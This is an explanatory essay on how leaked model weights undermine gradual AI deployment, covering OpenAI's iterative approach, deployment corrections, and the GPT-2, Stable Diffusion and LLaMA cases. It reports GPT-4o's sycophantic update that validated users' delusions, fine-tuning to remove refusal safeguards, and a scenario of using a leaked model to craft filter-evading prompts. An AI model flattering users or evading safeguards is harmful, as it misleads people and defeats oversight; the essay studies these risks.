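# Leaked model weights and plans for gradual AI deployment

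## What gradual deployment needs from the developer

In gradual deployment, a developer releases an AI model to a small group of users, watches what the model does and what people do with it, fixes faults, and then widens access. OpenAI has built much of its approach to safety on this practice, because tests before release miss things that turn up in ordinary use. Descriptions of the practice seldom mention that it requires the developer to hold the only copies of the model. Copies sometimes leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in March 2023, and it is an open question how much of a gradual plan still works afterward.

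### Weights and who holds them

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. Training sets the weights. A computer starts with random values, has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The weights store whatever the model has learned, from French grammar to a habit of refusing certain requests. To answer a question, a program turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. It picks one piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

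Anyone who has a model's weights file, the program that runs it and enough hardware can run the model without contacting its developer. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. Training such a model is expensive, but copying it costs no more than copying any other file of that size.

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. Most ChatGPT users, for example, send text to such computers and get text back, without access to the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has deliberately published for download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through the cloud or an API (a channel by which other programs send requests), downloadable, and fully open. These levels form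 a gradient for many purposes, but the developer's ability to withdraw a model drops sharply between the fourth and the fifth. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes this difference. While a model is closed, developers can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down. Once it is downloadable, anyone with a copy can duplicate, modify, host or share it out of the developer's sight. A leak has the same effect, even though the developer never decided to release the weights.

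Only some of a model's safeguards leak with its weights. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, so the leaked file includes that safeguard. Filters that scan requests and answers are separate programs on the host's machines, so the file doesn't include them. Fine-tuning, which is further training at a small fraction of the original cost, can undo the refusal training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

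### Why developers release in steps

The original argument for staged deployment was that it gave developers time. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explained that the gaps between versions "allow time for risk analyses" and that findings from the smaller models could guide decisions about the larger ones.

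*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of staging. In the first, a developer hosts a model for a while, studies it, and then releases the weights if the risk looks small. Nobody can reverse that release, so all the learning has to happen before it. In the second, the developer keeps the model hosted throughout and lets in more and more users, so it can easily update or decommission every running instance. This also limits the damage from whatever the developer overlooked, since a flaw does less harm in a weaker version than in a stronger one.

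OpenAI argued for gradual deployment across a whole series of models in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI thought planning in a vacuum was very difficult because the best decisions depend on the path the technology takes, and most expert predictions had been wrong so far. It therefore wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and learn from each through "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". Releasing weaker versions first would reduce the number of situations with only "one shot to get it right" and give governments and the public time to react while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI also called for public standards on when a developer should "pull a model from production use", which assumes that the developer can withdraw a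 model after deploying it.

Gradual deployment is an iterative safety strategy in which the developer deploys a model, observes its failures, and corrects them before the next, more capable model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, tied this strategy to the expectation that AI will progress through a continuous series of systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI said it had previously expected AGI to arrive in one jump, in which case lessons from today's systems would be of little use and even weak models would warrant outsized caution.

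Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had worked on those earlier releases and disputed this history. He argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 had already been iterative deployment, as The Decoder reported. His more serious complaint, according to Fortune (2025), was that the new post tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right about that, more of the dangerous surprises will come after release, so the ability to withdraw a model matters more.

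Neither OpenAI essay discusses what happens to the loop if someone steals the weights. The 2025 post mentions information security as one layer of defence among several. It says that developers deciding whether to share weights should consider how a malicious party could modify the model. For the riskiest models, it suggests limiting access to trusted users, or releasing tools that the AI has developed rather than the AI itself. These precautions are sensible, but they assume that the developer still controls access to the model.

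OpenAI's 2026 statements put more of the loop before public release. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave the model to some of its own staff, saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had not captured, and paused access. It then built new tests and monitoring from what it had seen and restored limited use. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. These results are the company's assessment of its own work on a small sample. OpenAI concluded that testing has to go together with close monitoring and "the ability to pause or roll back when needed".

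By November the company had formalised this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. The latest statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, goes further, proposing that progress past successive capability thresholds should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates it to 30 November and names Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, as its authors. The emphasis has shifted somewhat from learning through release towards proof in advance. If anything, this makes the security of the weights more important, because a working model is stored on the developer's computers during every stage before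 release, and a thief who takes it then bypasses the remaining stages.

### The loop at work: GPT-4o in April 2025

The clearest ordinary example of the loop is an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened nearly day by day.

OpenAI began sending out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreement because people sometimes like being agreed with. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. VentureBeat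 (2025) described widespread reports of ChatGPT supporting "outright delusions and destructive ideas".

OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the host places before every conversation. This quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The rollback ended roughly five days after the update reached its first users.

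Tests before the release had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model on the basis of the good results. It later called this the wrong decision. It began adding sycophancy tests, committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look fine, and planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases.

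The episode is mixed evidence for iterative deployment. Real use revealed a fault that formal testing had missed, and the rollback reached everyone within days. But human testers had noticed a hint of the problem before launch, so deployment was partly making up for the developer's failure to listen to them. The rollback also did nothing about advice that people had already taken.

OpenAI could roll back the update because every ChatGPT user was talking to a model on machines that OpenAI controlled or could direct, and the older version was still available to switch them to. *Open Technical Problems* uses this update as its example of what a closed developer can do when a model turns out to be hazardous. If people had downloaded the flattering version, OpenAI could have published a better one and asked them to switch. Some would have switched, but others might have kept the version they had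 because they preferred the flattery.

### Five powers

To run such a loop, the developer must be able to withhold a model, observe its use, restrict it, correct it and withdraw it.

Recent cases show most of these abilities separately. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation, according to the company's head of safety systems. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports two actions by Anthropic that combine observing and restricting. Anthropic said it had blocked scientists from using its Claude model in ways that could support biological weapons development, and had disrupted an actor with links to Iran that sought targeting recommendations for US naval forces. The new system prompt for GPT-4o was a correction. Older cases show withdrawal. Microsoft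 took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days.

Those last two figures come from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. It is the most detailed treatment of what a developer can do after release. A deployment correction is any such action taken to reduce harm, and the report sorts them into five kinds:

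- user-based restrictions, such as blocking particular people or serving only an approved list
- access frequency limits, such as a cap on prompts per hour
- capability or feature restrictions, such as filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can take in at once, or training a dangerous ability out of it
- use case restrictions, such as a ban on high-stakes applications
- shutdown, from removing the model from the market to destroying it

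The five kinds do not match the five powers one to one. Three of them, and much of the capability group, are ways of restricting. Filtering and retraining are closer to correcting, and shutdown is withdrawal. Withholding mostly falls outside the list because it comes before release, though the report includes a moratorium on putting a model back into service. Observing is not on the list because monitoring is a separate stage in the report, before any correction, since a developer has to detect a problem before responding to it.

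After a leak there are two copies to think about, and the powers come apart.

| Power | Matching deployment corrections | Over the developer's own copy | Over the leaked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Moratorium on redeployment | Kept | Lost. The holder has the model whatever stage its release had reached |
| Observe | None; monitoring comes first | Kept | Lost, apart from what victims, journalists or cloud companies report |
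| Restrict | User, frequency and use case limits; most capability limits | Kept, though a blocked user may turn to the leaked copy | Lost. No accounts, caps or outside filters apply |
| Correct | Output filtering; removal of dangerous abilities | Kept | Lost. The holder can ignore a fixed version or undo the fix |
| Withdraw | Shutdown | Kept | Lost. Hosts can remove copies they find, but nobody can show that none remain |

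O'Brien and colleagues say their corrections work only while access to the model "remains under control of the organization", which can lose that control through open release or theft. They call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models.

Cloud companies could provide a partial power to observe and withdraw a model, even a stolen one. Large models need a lot of memory and many chips, and most AI services of any size run in data centres that belong to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Those companies know who is renting the machines, so they could help to trace a harmful deployment to a customer and switch it off, much as web hosts take down the servers of illegal marketplaces. They could not do this if the holder of the model had its own data centre. Tracing an incident to the right provider and checking what a customer is actually running would also need further work,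 according to the paper.

The middle column is also riskier than it looks. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a company's best model leaks. A second company hosts a stronger model behind careful filters, which have so far prevented misuse. People now use the leaked model to devise prompts that get past those filters faster than the second company can patch them. The company has to shut its own model down, even for trusted customers, because attackers might break into their accounts. It restores service only after obtaining a copy of the leaked model and training its defences against it. The mechanism is plausible because attackers can practise on a leaked model unobserved, though defenders can do the same a little later.

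A developer that can withdraw a model may still choose not to. Withdrawing it breaks the products that customers have built on it and may send those customers to a competitor. According to the report, Tay and Galactica were withdrawn before anyone depended on them, and companies may hesitate more once customers rely heavily on their models. The alternative to a leak is therefore a developer who can correct problems and sometimes will, which is a lower standard than the table suggests.

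### What counts as a leak

A leak happens when people the developer did not authorise get the model's weights, whether an insider, a customer or a thief caused it. Reports of AI security incidents often confuse leaks with two other things.

Unauthorised use of a hosted model is different from theft of its weights. Someone who steals a password, or finds a prompt that gets the model to answer what it should refuse, can use the model but doesn't have a copy of it. The developer keeps all five powers, and can still close the account, fix the weakness for everybody, and search its logs for others who did the same. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) argues that even if companies secure their weights perfectly, people will keep testing how much harm they can do through the public service. Securing the weights and policing the service are therefore separate jobs, and doing one well is little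 evidence of doing the other well.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, copies abilities without copying weights. As with a leak, the developer has no control over the resulting model. But the copying has to go through the hosted service, where the developer has a chance to notice and stop it.

### The claim under test

The strong claim about leaks is that they permanently end the developer's ability to correct the model. For the leaked copy, this is close to true by definition, and experience with open-weight models supports it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risk, states that for published weights there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident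 to its source, and that one person's tampered version can serve many others because it spreads as easily as the original.

The claim is false as stated for everything else the developer does, because the developer can still fix the hosted copy and the next model. The disagreement is over whether correcting the hosted copy still prevents much harm once another copy has leaked, which depends on the facts of each leak.

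Hardware requirements limit the harm from leaked weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* expects the danger from the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, since running and fine-tuning them takes expertise as well as machines. That helps against a lone criminal but hardly at all against a government. The harm a leak adds also shrinks as the model ages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. On that estimate, much of what a stolen frontier model can do would be freely available within about a year anyway, so the leak takes away months of preparation. Calling a leak permanent is therefore accurate about the file but misleading about the harm, unless the harm can be done within those months.

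It is less certain how much a developer can still learn after a leak. Its hosted users still reveal faults, and the developer can apply those lessons to the next model, so the iterative part of the strategy continues. But the users whose behaviour the developer most needs to see also have the most reason to prefer an unmonitored copy, and they are likely to leave the hosted service first.

Open-weight models are also an imperfect guide to leaks. A developer who plans to publish a model can first test how easily others could remove its safeguards, and withhold it if they could do so too easily. A leaked model may have relied on filters that ran on the developer's server and were not stolen with it. Researchers can examine a published model and defenders can prepare for it, but a stolen one may have a single holder who tells nobody. The developer could then spend months correcting its own copy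 without knowing that another exists.

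## GPT-2 in 2019 and Stable Diffusion in 2022

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and Stability AI did the same with its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022. Both companies eventually published the full weights, so staging could affect only when outsiders got the models and what the companies learned before then. Outsiders got ahead of both schedules by training a model similar to GPT-2 and by obtaining Stable Diffusion itself before its public release.

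### GPT-2's four versions

GPT-2 takes a piece of text and continues it. OpenAI trained four versions in different sizes, measured in parameters (essentially the number of weights). The larger versions generally wrote more coherent text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only the smallest version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). OpenAI was worried about fake news, emails that impersonate people, and automated abuse on social media.

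| Month in 2019 | Version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the staged release and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

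Between stages, OpenAI did its own research and gave four universities and institutes early access to the larger versions, some of it hosted. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* summarises the agreement, which barred partners from passing the model to anyone else and required an update every four weeks. Partners also had to submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI recognised that every extra partner made a hack or leak more likely, so it kept the group small, and nothing leaked.

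The most useful partner work came from Cornell University, where Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. They gave the model the opening of a New York Times article, had it write many continuations, and picked out the most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to the real article. This measured what a propagandist could do by choosing the best of many outputs. A second study removed the hand-picking and scored credibility out of ten. The three versions, from smallest to largest, scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. Going from 355 to 774 million parameters raised the score much more than going from 774 million to 1.5 billion, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the largest version.

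Here staged release worked as its designers hoped, but the other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to catch. OpenAI's own best detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's output. In August OpenAI had written that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In November it acknowledged that 95% was too low for a detector to be used on its own, but still released the model.

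OpenAI also looked for misuse, though it could only do so from outside because it had already published the smaller versions of GPT-2. Its staff read public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation, and found people discussing misuse but no sign of anyone building a tool for it. The discussion had died down by mid-May. This was weak evidence about skilled groups, as OpenAI admitted, since governments and serious criminals don't discuss their plans on public forums.

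In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan, but it named no threshold, so it is hard to say what result would have stopped the last release. By November the decision mattered less, because other groups had published larger language models.

### Outsiders train their own GPT-2

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described training his own 1.5-billion-parameter model before OpenAI released its full version of GPT-2. It took him about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google covered the main expense, time on its specialised chips, through a research programme. In June he announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to, but he changed his mind after talking with researchers.

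By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 in some form, but none had published a model of the largest size. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released the weights of a model that size, OpenGPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, explains how they replicated GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages from upvoted Reddit links but had not released the full collection. The students built a similar collection by gathering links with more than three upvotes, extracting the text, and removing duplicates and very short documents. They adapted the training code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and split text into pieces using a component that OpenAI had published with its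 small models. They valued the computing at about $50,000. They could not match OpenAI's training data exactly, and OpenAI did not answer their questions. Even so, on most of the test collections their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI had reported for GPT-2.

Two students with no experience of language modelling reproduced GPT-2 and objected to OpenAI's plan to delay its release. One of their two objections was that delay protects people only if the model is hard to reproduce. Since they had managed it, they concluded that an "overwhelming number of interested parties" could too. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* reported that they wanted to show you don't need to be an elite lab to do this.

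The students were right about the skill needed to replicate GPT-2 but probably overstated how many people could do it. The same Google programme supplied the chips for OpenGPT-2 and for Leahy's model. A spammer would have had to find the $50,000 or persuade Google to provide the chips. The students' argument leaves out that one group publishing its model was enough to end the delay for everybody, because most interested parties could then download OpenGPT-2 instead of replicating GPT-2 themselves.

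Their second objection was that defenders need the model too. The Grover researchers had found that a large text generator was very good at detecting its own output and that of related models, which suggested that withholding generators weakens detection. OpenAI's results partly contradict this. Its best detector was a version of RoBERTa, a published model that cannot write text, fine-tuned on samples of GPT-2's output. It worked better than a fine-tuned GPT-2 of equal size. Defenders could therefore do much of their work with the sample texts OpenAI had released in May. They would still have needed the weights to study text from versions of the model fine-tuned by attackers, which was harder to detect.

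OpenAI conceded much of the first objection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* states that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy once the company had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, because motivated people could reproduce the results. OpenAI thought that staging mainly affected attackers with little or moderate skill, and it finished the remaining stages largely to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Before the announcement, it also did not know how quickly other labs would build something similar, and afterwards it mostly could not find out how far they had got.

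### Stable Diffusion leaks before its public release

Stable Diffusion makes an image from a written description. Researchers at LMU Munich and Runway, a company that makes AI tools for images and video, led the work, and Stability AI trained the model on its cluster of 4,000 chips. The model was small enough to run on a good home graphics card, so anyone who got the file would have little trouble using it.

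Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 report before writing her survey of release methods, describes the first stage as access to a hosted model. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, more than 10,000 people were testing the model and making 1.7 million images a day. But the announcement also let approved researchers get the weights themselves from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kirn (2022), in *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release*, dates this access to 10 August. Eight days later, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had access. According to 80 Level, a website for digital artists, the team limited the weights to academic research as a precaution against misuse and harm, and planned to follow with a public release under a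 licence with ethical terms.

Stable Diffusion's weights then appeared on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to 17 August, based on a single press article. ActuIA, a French AI magazine, gives much the same account. If that date is right, the leak came seven days after researchers received the weights and five days before the public release, which Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, dates to 22 August.

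Solaiman says the leak happened 12 days after the hosted release. The two accounts agree if she was counting from the start of the hosted test and that test began around 5 August. This is possible, since Fortune (2024) reports that the company unveiled the generator in early August. But the research and public releases were also exactly 12 days apart, so her figure may be a mistake.

Who leaked the file remains unclear. The 10,000 testers could not have leaked it just by using the hosted model. That leaves the organisations that built and distributed it, the thousand or so researchers, and anyone who broke into one of their computers. The simplest explanation is that a researcher passed on a copy, though there is no direct evidence for this. Solaiman warns that an organisation can't fully monitor whether approved users send weights to others, and that researchers tend to share within their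 own circles. OpenAI had the same worry about four partners.

Stability AI meant to use the period before public release to learn from the test and add safeguards. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* lists two, a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use and a classifier that removed unwanted images. Neither was part of the weights. Users could adjust the classifier or switch it off, and a licence does little to deter someone making fakes anonymously. The published weights, version 1.4, had only slightly more training than version 1.3, which researchers already had. The leak therefore gave malicious users nearly the same model five days before its official release. Those five days mattered to the celebrities whose faces 4chan used, but the official release would have exposed them to the same thing.

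Stability AI went ahead with the public release, and its announcement did not mention the leak. The company made a larger correction in November with version 2. Fortune (2022) reported that it had cleaned the training data to make sexual images harder to produce. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to prevent either images of children or pornography, because a model that could make both could combine them. In one sense this followed the iterative strategy, but anyone who preferred version 1 could keep using it.

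Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) give some idea of what the deliberate release made possible. They found more than 34,000 downloadable image model variants meant for making fakes of identifiable people. People had downloaded them more than 15 million times since late 2022. Some build on Stable Diffusion and others on Flux, a later image model. Anyone could get the Stable Diffusion weights legitimately from 22 August, so these variants can't be blamed on the leak that month.

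Other organisations besides Stability AI could also release the model. When Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, the site received a takedown request. In *Report : Legal issue(s)*, the public discussion of the request, Hugging Face asked Runway and Stability AI to explain their positions, while some users argued that the model belonged to Stability AI. A plan for gradual release has to bind everyone who has a copy of the weights, and here the organisations that had them disagreed about who could publish them.

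Image models leaked twice more within a year. In October 2022 thieves took the image model of NovelAI, a company that sold access to it. In July 2023 the weights of SDXL 0.9, a larger Stability AI model, leaked from a research release much like the one in 2022. Stability AI published the finished version, SDXL 1.0, on 26 July, so this leak again came less than a month before the public release. NovelAI, by contrast, had no plan to publish its model.

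### Rebuilding a model and copying it

OpenGPT-2 and the 4chan leak of Stable Diffusion both made a model public ahead of the developer's schedule, but replicating a model took more time and money than copying one. OpenGPT-2 came out six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and used about $50,000 worth of computing. Those six months left time for the first Cornell study and three of the four GPT-2 releases. Stable Diffusion leaked within about a week of reaching researchers, and copying it required only a connection fast enough to download a few gigabytes.

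Replication also gives outsiders only a similar model. Gokaslan and Cohen used different data, so their model may not have had the same weaknesses as GPT-2. A leaked copy has exactly the abilities and faults of the original. This helps the developer, whose test findings apply fully to the stolen copy, but it also helps attackers, who can study the copy to learn how the hosted model behaves.

Developers can influence replication in ways they can't influence a leak that has already happened. They can publish less about their methods, since the students relied partly on components that OpenAI had released. They can also talk to replicators, who in 2019 were mostly identifiable researchers with reputations. Leahy held back his model after a few conversations, but there was nobody comparable to approach on 4chan. Persuasion is fragile because it has to work on every group, though it had worked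 for six months.

A developer can therefore treat replication as a deadline. It may misjudge the date, as OpenAI did, but it can plan to finish its studies before then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so developers still face such a deadline from rivals. A leak, by contrast, can end a stage of deployment on any day, including the first.

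How much harm such a leak does depends on what the developer still had to find out. Suppose one of OpenAI's partners had leaked the largest GPT-2 in May 2019. OpenAI would have lost six months to prepare, though its partners could have continued their studies. After those studies, OpenAI decided the model was safe enough to publish, so the leak would probably have done little harm. But OpenAI did not know that in May, and it had staged the release to find out.

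## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

In 2019 OpenAI gave the larger versions of GPT-2 to only four partners, because each additional partner made a leak more likely. Meta took a bigger risk in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to any researcher whose application it approved. About a week later, someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. Stability AI had gone ahead with a planned release after its own leak, but Meta had announced no public release and tried to get the copies removed, so LLaMA is the best early test of whether a developer can recall a leaked language model.

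### From application form to torrent

On 24 February, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced a model in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta wanted to help researchers who lacked the computers to study large models. It issued the weights under a noncommercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and said it would decide case by case which academics, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could have them. The checks may have been light, as The Decoder noted that many people on Reddit said Meta had given them access without much questioning.

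Meta gave each approved applicant a personal link to download the LLaMA weights, without first offering outsiders a hosted version. The plan therefore depended on every recipient keeping the files private.

A leaked copy of LLaMA was also unusually useful, because the models were small enough to use on modest hardware. *LLaMA*, the paper that Meta's researchers published with the model, explains that they wanted the best performance for a given amount of computing to run it. They therefore trained fairly small models on a great deal of text, up to 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words). On most benchmarks, the version with 13 billion parameters beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

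A 4chan user called "llamanon" posted a link to the weights on the site. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post at 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* says Friday, and most accounts give 3 March. Meta would not tell reporters whether the files were genuine, but The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that an engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared them with the official ones and confirmed that they matched.

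Meta kept LLaMA's code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and anyone can propose a change through a "pull request". Somebody then used one to propose that Meta add the leaked link beside its application form to "save bandwidth". On 4 March a second pull request included links to copies on Hugging Face.

That weekend, Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who goes by shawwn on GitHub, discovered that the leaker had by mistake included the personal download link from Meta in the leaked files, and that the link still worked. Presser told The Verge that he found it while waiting for a slow download. He used it to download the weights from Meta's servers in about half an hour, then told others about it, and for roughly two hours those servers were the fastest source of the leaked model.

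Meta then disabled the link, at about two in the morning Presser's time. He already had the files, so he uploaded them in 90 minutes to a storage service that didn't charge for downloads, and changed his published script to fetch them from there. The full set now took a little over an hour and a half to download. Meta had reacted quickly, but disabling the link only stopped downloads from its own copy.

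Meta could probably have identified the leaker by checking the personal links it had issued. Presser assumed the leaker was an approved researcher, but Meta never discussed the leak's origin with The Verge. Identifying the person might have deterred the next leaker, but it would not have retrieved the leaked files.

### What it took to run

The four models together came to 235 gigabytes, or almost exactly two bytes per parameter. People soon shrank them by quantisation, which stores each weight at lower precision and loses some quality. The sizes below are calculated from the parameter counts. Real files are slightly larger because they also store numbers for decoding the weights.

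| Version | As leaked (16 bits per weight) | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 13 GB | 7 GB | 3 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 7 GB |
| 33 billion | 65 GB | 33 GB | 16 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 33 GB |

A model has to fit in a machine's memory to run at a reasonable speed. The largest version normally needed eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, which very few hobbyists could afford. With its weights stored at 8 bits each, it fitted on one, and one user reported renting an A100 for $1.50 an hour. Analytics India Magazine reported that people ran the smallest version on an ordinary gaming card, and that one researcher ran it on a desktop processor at several words a second.

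The Verge was right that downloading LLaMA would do very little for the average internet user. The model continued text and had not been trained to hold a conversation. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit lab EleutherAI, expected hardware to be the main limit on its use, because most people could not run the largest version.

For a few days, many people who got the model running thought it was bad. Presser traced the poor output to the settings in Meta's code, which made the choice of each next word too random and did nothing to stop the model repeating itself. He fixed the settings, published them, and judged the results close to GPT-3. Because the leak was public, thousands of people were trying things out and telling each other what worked. A thief working alone might have needed longer to find the problem.

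### Why the takedowns failed

The 4chan post pointed to a torrent, a file or set of files that people share through BitTorrent, which needs no central host. A program cuts the data into pieces and calculates a short fingerprint of each one. Someone who wants the data needs only a link, a line of text that identifies the whole set. Their program finds other people who have it, fetches different pieces from different people, and checks the pieces against the fingerprints. It starts passing pieces on before its own copy is complete, so each new downloader can become a source. To stop the sharing, Meta would have had to get all these people to disconnect, in whatever country they lived, and anyone with a full copy could have started again.

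Hosted copies helped keep the torrent available. The files on Presser's mirror were identical to those in the torrent, so anyone could download them quickly from him and immediately start sharing them through BitTorrent.

Meta could use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets a copyright owner send a notice to a company hosting an infringing copy. The company protects itself from liability by removing the copy. Meta began sending notices on 6 March, first targeting copies of the weights, and the uploads it named went offline. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, published a notice and warned users not to upload LLaMA. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes this notice as concerning a copy on GitHub, while other accounts place the copy on Hugging Face.

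Two weeks later, on 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice for Presser's script. In it, a contractor declared that the page infringed Meta's rights in LLaMA, and that most of its forks, the copies other users had made of it, did too. GitHub has a rule for such cases when there are more than a hundred forks, and by the next day it had removed the entire network of 403 copies. The script was a short program that told a computer where to find the weights, so removing it did not stop the torrent or affect the copies of the weights on private disks.

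The notices left fewer copies of LLaMA on the obvious sites and gave companies a reason to stay away, but a determined person could still get the model within hours. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that this was "the worst place of all", because the public still had little access while "every malicious actor" who looked for the model could have it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, complained of the same imbalance and expected bad actors to use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers respected Meta's rules.

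### Does anyone own the weights?

In its notices, Meta claimed copyright in LLaMA, but it is doubtful that US copyright law protects model weights. The law requires a human author, and training sets the weights automatically. It also excludes anything purely functional, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that weights are largely not copyrightable.

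Meta could answer that its engineers chose the data, the algorithm and the settings. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether such choices amount to authorship. It also raises the possibility, awkward for Meta, that if the weights are a compressed version of the training texts, they are a copy or derivative work of those texts, and the texts' writers would have rights in the weights. LLaMA's training data included Books3, a large collection of books that Presser himself had assembled.

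In August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reported that there was still no settled precedent on the matter and that protection for weights was unlikely.

A licence can also work as a contract, which does not always depend on copyright. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Whoever leaked LLaMA had accepted Meta's terms and broke them, while someone who got the files from a torrent had no agreement with Meta. Henderson and Lemley also point out that by 2024 no developer had tried to enforce such terms in court, even against people who used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without consent.

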